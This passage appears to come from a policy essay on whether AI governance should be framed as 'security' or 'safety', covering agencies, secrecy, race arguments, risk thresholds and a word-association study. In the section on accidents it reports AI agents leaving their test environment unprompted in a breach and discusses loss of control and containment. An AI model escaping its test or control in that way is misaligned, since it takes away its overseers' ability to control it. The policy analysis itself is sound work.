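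Trippenbach and colleagues add that officials and interest groups tend to decide issues that voters aren't paying attention to. If so, a security framing would help mainly by persuading people in office. This may have happened in 2026, when, according to the policy writer Anton Leicht, small banks' worries about cyberattacks got Bessent involved.

### Agencies and thresholds

A government that treats AI as a security problem can use agencies that already have skilled staff, security clearances and contacts with infrastructure companies. These agencies can also measure some of the threats they fear, for example by counting how many simulated networks a model breaks into. A new safety regulator might need years to develop comparable staff and tests.

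The drawback of using existing agencies is that they bring their own interests. The core of Germany's planned AI institute would be the Federal Office for Information Security, covering "security", and the Federal Network Agency, covering "safety", according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The founding decision by Germany's National Security Council seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. A senior official has since indicated that the institute will be broader, and LawAI describes its scope as unsettled.

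In the American cases, the resources were less impressive than supporters of a security framing suggest. The June order set up a cyber benchmark quickly, but officials classified the benchmark, so outsiders can't judge its quality. The Commerce Department used a security power against Fable 5 without identifying any threshold the model had crossed. California's safety law, by contrast, has a public and countable trigger, the number of operations used in training, although this is a crude measure of danger. Cyber skill is inherently easy to test, but a security agency would find it as hard as anyone else to measure a model's tendency to escape control.

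### The trouble with "safety"

Some people prefer "security" mainly because they think "safety" has become unusable. Cisco's definition of AI safety includes fairness, while the International AI Safety Report's covers misuse and malfunctions, so a legislator who promises "AI safety" may be promising several things. The Center for AI Policy observed in 2025 that some people had come to include emotional harm in the term, which it called "a highly partisan issue". JD Vance associated safety with governments that decide what people may read.

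In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, Leicht says that Republicans associated safety with Biden-era regulation and opposed it, while Democrats didn't care enough to campaign for it. But he warns safety advocates against simply renaming their cause "security". Politicians would recognise the same people with the same proposals and ask what the difference was, and "security sounds great to Republicans" would be a poor answer. Advocates would have to give something up, perhaps their objections to an AI race.

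Jay Obernolte's bill to put "security" in CAISI's name fits this advice, because it also focuses the centre's duties on attackers. The bill passed its committee unanimously. But the word "safety" has regained some favour among Republicans since 2025. Obernolte's own FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and seven Republicans helped found the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

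A "security" framing would not keep AI policy out of disputes over speech either. Howard Lutnick complained in 2025 that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship. "Security" is also at least as vague as "safety".

### Accidents without an attacker

The Center for AI Policy objected to the British renaming because every harm the government listed had a clear perpetrator. An official who looks only for perpetrators would miss a system that fails by itself. The center expected this problem to grow as people delegated more decisions to AI in water management, electricity grids, financial markets and war. It didn't mind if the United States copied the new name, provided the American institute kept working on technical faults as well as misuse.

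Security specialists can reply that their methods also work against accidents. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent testing failures at frontier developers came from faulty test environments, not from models outwitting the developers, and that cybersecurity standards already years old would have prevented them. He also thinks Congress could plausibly require incident reports.

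*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, partly agrees. It describes two reactions to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents left their test without being told to. AI safety researchers saw a crisis in alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. The essay accepts that known methods of control would have prevented the breach, and it would hold AI companies liable for what their agents do. But it argues that controlling more capable agents will take further research, usable tools and organisational changes so that companies apply them.

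Even with better research, containment may not prevent harm from mistakes an AI system makes while using the access its job requires. Suppose a grid operator authorises a system to open and close circuit breakers, and it blacks out a city because it misreads the load. Stricter permissions would not have prevented the blackout, because the system used only the access it needed. The operator needed to test how reliably the system reads the load, as an aircraft maker tests a wing.

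A security framing can include loss of control. Britain's AI Safety Institute kept studying it after becoming the AI Security Institute. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA look for cyber threats and weapons, but the published list of threats doesn't include loss of control.

### Power exercised in secret

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about how much power officials acquire than about which dangers they overlook. He thinks governments have a duty to respond to dangerous models and will inevitably treat them as a security matter. He predicts that officials will accumulate control through many small decisions, each of which looks reasonable at the time.

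At first, officials have no clear authority over releases, but companies consult them anyway, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Officials then make the arrangement formal. Once the NSA sees models before anyone else, it can slow a release without forbidding it, for instance by taking longer to test the model. Because its findings are secret, it can also claim that nobody else knows enough to do the work, and this becomes harder to dispute as civilian agencies lose staff and access. Leicht fears that the arrangement could last, because a government with the best models could use them to monitor chips and rival developers.

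Events since June fit much of this account. The administration has not published its review framework, and Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Komaitis (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* that governments have for years cited cybersecurity to justify keeping data within their borders and supervising networks more closely, often exaggerating the danger. He thinks the danger from AI is real but doesn't justify more central control, since attacks cross borders and no government can secure the internet alone.

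Some secrecy is justified because published weaknesses can help attackers. Secrecy also occurs outside intelligence agencies. CAISI, a civilian body, stopped publishing research in 2026, and a California safety law exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

Leicht's remedies would spread power more widely. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and outside evaluators who become better at testing than the NSA, so that the agency cannot claim to be the only competent body. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even an imperfect one, because legislators who act after a disaster often give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in haste after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

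### A reason to race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) objects to a different use of national security, as a reason for fewer rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. This belief depends on the assumptions that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

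Abiri disputes all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The British institute's comparison of open and closed models supports the same conclusion. A lead of a few months can still be valuable for repairing software, but somebody has to arrange early access and coordinate the repairs, so a short lead is a poor reason to do without rules.

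His case on innovation is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. Car makers had years to adapt to emission standards. A 30-day review could harm an AI developer far more if its competitors release new models every few weeks.

On the third assumption, Abiri describes how deregulation could weaken a country over time. In the near term, it would leave cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation unchecked. Later, it would remove safeguards against biological weapons and eventually encourage governments and companies to deploy systems they can't control. He is therefore disputing what security requires, without rejecting it as a goal.

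Vance's speech in Paris and CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation both fit Abiri's description. But the same administration didn't fit it in June 2026, when it cited national security to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Officials who fear losing a race tend to want fewer rules, while officials who fear an attack want more, and both can cite security. Voters seem closer to those who fear an attack. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in a poll of 18 June, two-thirds of respondents ranked keeping powerful AI from adversaries above faster innovation, while 21% preferred faster innovation.

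### How safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf feared that Britain's institute would clear models for military use too easily. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which she wrote with a colleague at the AI Now Institute (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), argues more broadly that talk of an arms race is loosening standards that engineers developed during an actual arms race.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis, suggested that the upper limit for the risk from nuclear power should be about one death a year for every 10,000 people, or 200 deaths a year in a city of two million. He also said that experts should estimate how large a risk is, while society, through its elected institutions, should decide how much risk to accept. The point at which someone must act to reduce a risk is called the risk threshold.

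According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over both jobs. These groups justify quick adoption by pointing to China or the danger of human extinction, and they use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" with less demanding meanings. An army might then buy a system that would have failed the older tests. Because military standards can influence civilian ones, the weaker standards could spread to hospitals and power stations. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise both the security argument and the modern AI safety vocabulary, and would return to the traditional engineering definition of safety.

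Their method works best when somebody can specify the use. An engineer can estimate how often a targeting aid misidentifies a vehicle, but a general chatbot has too many uses to list, and an attacker will look for the worst one. Starr's limit also assumes a fairly stable failure rate, an assumption that doesn't hold when someone is attacking the system.

Trump's memorandum on military AI gives the criticism some support, since it required controllable systems but mainly instructed agencies to adopt AI faster. Yet rules framed around safety have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave assessors to decide how probable a catastrophe must be to outweigh a model's benefits.

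### "Cybersecurity" in place of a reason

In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (October 2026) cautioned that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They welcomed Congress's new interest and compared proposals that would give power to different people, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a role for Homeland Security, and a proposal by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, for a kill switch controlled by private companies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, who chose the Commerce Department, said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

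Calling the danger a cybersecurity problem doesn't help a legislator choose among regulatory options. A legislator also has to decide who can judge the evidence, who has a conflict of interest, and who can overrule a bad decision. Ted Lieu, for example, said little about why Homeland Security should have the power to shut models down. The order against Fable 5 is a clearer example, because officials responded to a jailbreak by sorting users by nationality.

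Careful security work partly answers this criticism. Specialists normally begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. If Lutnick's officials had published even a short one, others could have asked why it covered a nurse in Toronto. The officials' mistake was to use the word "security" without doing the analysis that usually goes with it.

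### Securitisation and three governments' vocabularies

In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as a threat to survival that requires extraordinary measures. A speaker names the threat and what it endangers, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, officials can do things that ordinary politics would prevent, such as acting in secret or skipping public consultation. The theory concerns what people allow a government to do about a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

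By this standard, Kyle changed a name without claiming any exceptional power. Lutnick's order comes much closer to claiming one, because he gave one company 90 minutes to comply, without public consultation. The bills in Congress move away from exceptional power. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make it an ordinary legal power by having emergency orders expire and giving the developer a hearing.

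People who study AI policy disagree about whether exceptional measures are justified. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, so a government may have to stop companies from selling some products. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies that governments should make society better able to withstand attacks through normal policymaking. The essay concedes that this is slow, and that officials find it easier to justify restrictions on a few AI companies than demands on everyone else. But it warns that governments that neglect this work may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures. Trump's June order contained some of each approach, offering cybersecurity tools to rural hospitals and arranging early access to models.

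Researchers have also tried to measure how governments talk about AI. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

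NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they never appear apart. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows and appear together in 5%. Chance would predict 1%, so the score is about 0.54.

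| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" (*anquan* in Chinese) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |
| What the government regulates, as Guo and Zhang interpret it | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Part of the social and technical infrastructure |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but govern different things. Officials associate "safety" with certificates in Brussels and with social stability in Beijing. If Guo and Zhang are right, a country's legal habits may shape its rules more than its choice of vocabulary does.

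The study has clear limits as evidence about regulation. Word patterns don't show what a rule does in practice. The American texts include Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, so they are a poor guide to policy in 2026. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the words associated with it reflect two ideas that English speakers can separate. The researchers also chose which phrases to treat as single terms, and other choices might have produced different scores.

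### Other explanations for the rules

Even where a rule matches its label, the label may not have caused the rule. Governments may instead regulate whichever danger appears first. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, models gained skill at cyberattack when companies trained them to write software, and similar effects can be expected in biology, where the leading developers want their models to do research. If a model had first alarmed officials by designing a pathogen, the June order might have given the leading role to a health agency. This explanation fits the order well, since it followed Claude Mythos Preview by less than two months, but it fits California less well, because legislators there covered biological weapons and loss of control in 2025, before models had caused comparable alarm about either.

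The security framing may also reflect the legal powers officials already have. Lutnick could restrict exports in an afternoon, but no statute let him recall an unsafe model, so he may have described the problem in terms that suited the power he had. Leicht points to the arms-export rules, the export regulations and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry in the name of national defence. He thinks a president could use them to turn an AI company into something close to a government body. Existing powers explain less about the framing of legislation, since Congress can create new ones.

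Party politics clearly influenced the vocabulary. The Trump administration removed "safety" from CAISI's name, while the three states with frontier-model laws all have Democratic governors. But all three federal bills have sponsors from both parties, and some of the sharpest disagreements were inside the administration. Sacks opposed the early version of the June order, while Bessent wanted more oversight. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* described the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fighting over who should be in charge. Each side had reason to describe the danger as something its own staff understood.

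Lobbying is harder to trace. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the power of technology companies and to new political action committees that support candidates opposed to AI regulation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework on 2 June. That same week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, and Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a draft bill. The timing shows that OpenAI wanted influence at a critical moment, but it doesn't show how much influence the company had.

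Industry pressure affected the strength of the rules more visibly than their subjects. After some industry officials asked for a shorter review, the order signed in June gave the government less time with new models than the May draft had. In California, legislators trying to satisfy opponents cut the maximum penalty. One of these rules was framed in terms of security and the other in terms of safety, and both became weaker before they took effect.
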